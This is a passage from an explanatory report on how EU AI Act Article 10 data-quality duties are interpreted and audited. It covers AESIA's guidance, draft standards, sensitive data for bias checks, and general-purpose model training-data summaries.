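An outside auditor will not always be involved. Notified bodies are the independent organisations that member states appoint to check products. The amended Act lists the types of system for which they can seek appointment, and the only Annex III systems on that list are biometric. For the other Annex III uses, the provider assesses itself, and an authority may ask for the file later. Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies will evaluate systems for hiring and for grading students, but those systems are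 not on the list.

### How a Spanish regulator reads Article 10

*Guía de datos y gobernanza de datos* (2025), from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, is one of the first official attempts to turn the article into practical steps. The guide, the seventh in a series, came out of a pilot in which companies tested the rules with regulators. It is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus.

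AESIA's guide rearranges the article into a process that starts with deciding what information the system needs and ends with deleting the data. It puts relevance, representativeness and completeness under the initial assessment of what data are available and how much the team needs. This is sensible because a team that considers representativeness only after filming has to film again. The guide also adds steps the article does not name, such as sampling and transforming data, and uses an insulin pump and a system for promoting employees as examples.

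In places the guide is stricter than the law. Its summary states that data will be representative, complete and free of errors, and omits the Act's qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", although the guide prints the full article a page later. The guide also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. If a hospital controls the scans it feeds into a model, the Act makes it responsible for the suitability of those inputs, and AESIA concludes that the hospital must take the same measures as the provider. A provider that follows the guide will probably satisfy the authority in Spain, but another country's authority might read the article differently.

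### What standards demand in numbers

A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists the completed quality management standard as EN 18286:2026. The data standard, prEN 18284, was still a project in August 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

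*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides by Davenport, the convenor of the responsible working group, outlines a draft from June 2025. The draft has chapters on raw data, labels, manipulated data, maintenance and retirement, and one on the "semantic independence of testing data". This presumably means that test examples should differ in content from training examples, so two frames of the same crossing would not count as independent.

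The international series ISO/IEC 5259 appeared in 2024, and the European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, are working on adopting it. *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) covers measures of data quality and how to report them. *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) covers the management process and states that it defines no detailed process, methods or metrics. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full standard and has a limited life.

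In the United States, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), in January 2025. Its web page was still marked "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The final version was on the FDA's B-list, which covers documents the agency will finish if it has the resources. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations and monitor it after release. The FDA's guidance on change control plans is final, and the agency reissued it in August 2025.

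| Document | Status | Figures for the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None; the provider sets its own thresholds |
| prEN 18284 | Project | Plans metrics; any limits are not final |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Published 2024 | Ways to measure, without a general pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | Published 2024 | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Properties to show; the manufacturer sets the limits |
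| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | No general minimum |

EASA's objectives for aviation set no figures either, for good reason. An insulin pump and a tool for sorting job applications can tolerate very different error rates, so a single minimum would be too low for one or too high for the other. But standards could still prescribe a method, requiring every provider to state a tolerable failure rate for each hazard, a confidence level, and the number of independent cases that follow from them. An auditor could then check the arithmetic and challenge the failure rate. Without such a rule, a provider can call however many cases it already has sufficient.

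### Checking for bias with sensitive data

The developer has to know which pedestrians use wheelchairs or belong to particular ethnic groups to find out whether the detector misses them more often than others. European law treats data on health and ethnic origin as special categories and normally forbids using them without a specific legal ground. This can make it hard to check whether the data are as representative as Article 10 requires.

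Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which the Omnibus introduced to replace Article 10(5), lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, not share them with other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. It already applies, so providers can start checking for bias before their other duties begin.

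EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the change weakens or complicates the safeguards. The European Union replies in the regulation's preamble that the same conditions apply as before. Both have a point, because the conditions are the same but many more organisations can now rely on them. The National Law Review reported that two European data protection bodies had asked in January that the checks remain strictly necessary and the scope clearly limited. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary", though Davenport lists them among phrases that are hard to turn into a standard.

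Statistics can help to define what is necessary. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the detector misses 10 per cent of people in one group and 5 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs about 435 independent encounters from each group, so nobody has to label the ethnic origin of everyone in a million street images. Explicit consent is a separate legal ground, so the developer can also recruit volunteers who explicitly agree to this use of their data.

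The conditions make auditing harder, however. If the developer deletes the group labels after correcting the bias, an auditor cannot repeat the measurement later, and the ban on access by other parties may keep an outside auditor from seeing the labels at all. As a partial solution, the auditor could write or approve the test program beforehand and receive only the totals for each group. The developer would keep the program, the totals and the hashes after deleting the labels. The auditor would still have to trust that the labels were right, and the totals for very small groups might reveal who was in them.

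### When a complete file describes a poor data set

The datasheet for the million sunny images could record the camera, date, labeller and hash of every image, and a detector trained on them would still fail in rain. An auditor who only checks that every field has an entry would pass the dataset. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Teams have a reason to work on the properties they know an auditor will count, and variety is the hardest to count.

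An accurate datasheet makes weaknesses in the data visible, but only for the factors it lists. If it states that all the images come from one city in sunshine, anyone who compares it with the ODD can quickly reject the data, and an auditor who did not make the comparison would be at fault. The comparison would not reveal a gap in a factor that nobody listed, such as the cobbled streets in an earlier example, because the datasheet has no field for it.

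Auditors can test a developer's claim by collecting a little data of their own. Suppose the developer claims a miss rate below 1 per cent, and the auditor films 30 independent encounters in a town that the developer has never visited. If the true miss rate there is 10 per cent, the detector has an 82 per cent chance of missing at least two people. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance is only 4 per cent. Two misses would therefore be a strong reason to reopen the audit. Thirty encounters are too few to confirm the developer's claim, but a few evenings of filming can reveal a serious gap.

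### Training-data summaries for general-purpose models

Developers who build on someone else's pre-trained model often cannot write a datasheet for its training data. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data using the Commission's template.

By March 2026, few developers had published the required summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found five summaries to assess, mostly from developers of open models. They judged four adequate and failed the one for Microsoft's Phi. The summary for Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative, received top marks throughout. They found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although some companies had published a paragraph or two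 about their data. They argue that large companies could produce these summaries, since small teams had done so.

The Commission could not enforce the duty at that time. Its power to fine these providers starts on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged. The March count therefore shows what companies did without the threat of a fine, and their behaviour may have changed since. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

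Even a good summary would be of limited use to someone auditing the pedestrian detector. The template is partly meant to help copyright holders, so it calls for the main sources, such as the largest web domains. An auditor might learn from the summary that a model was trained on photographs from a photo-sharing site, but not which conditions those photographs covered.
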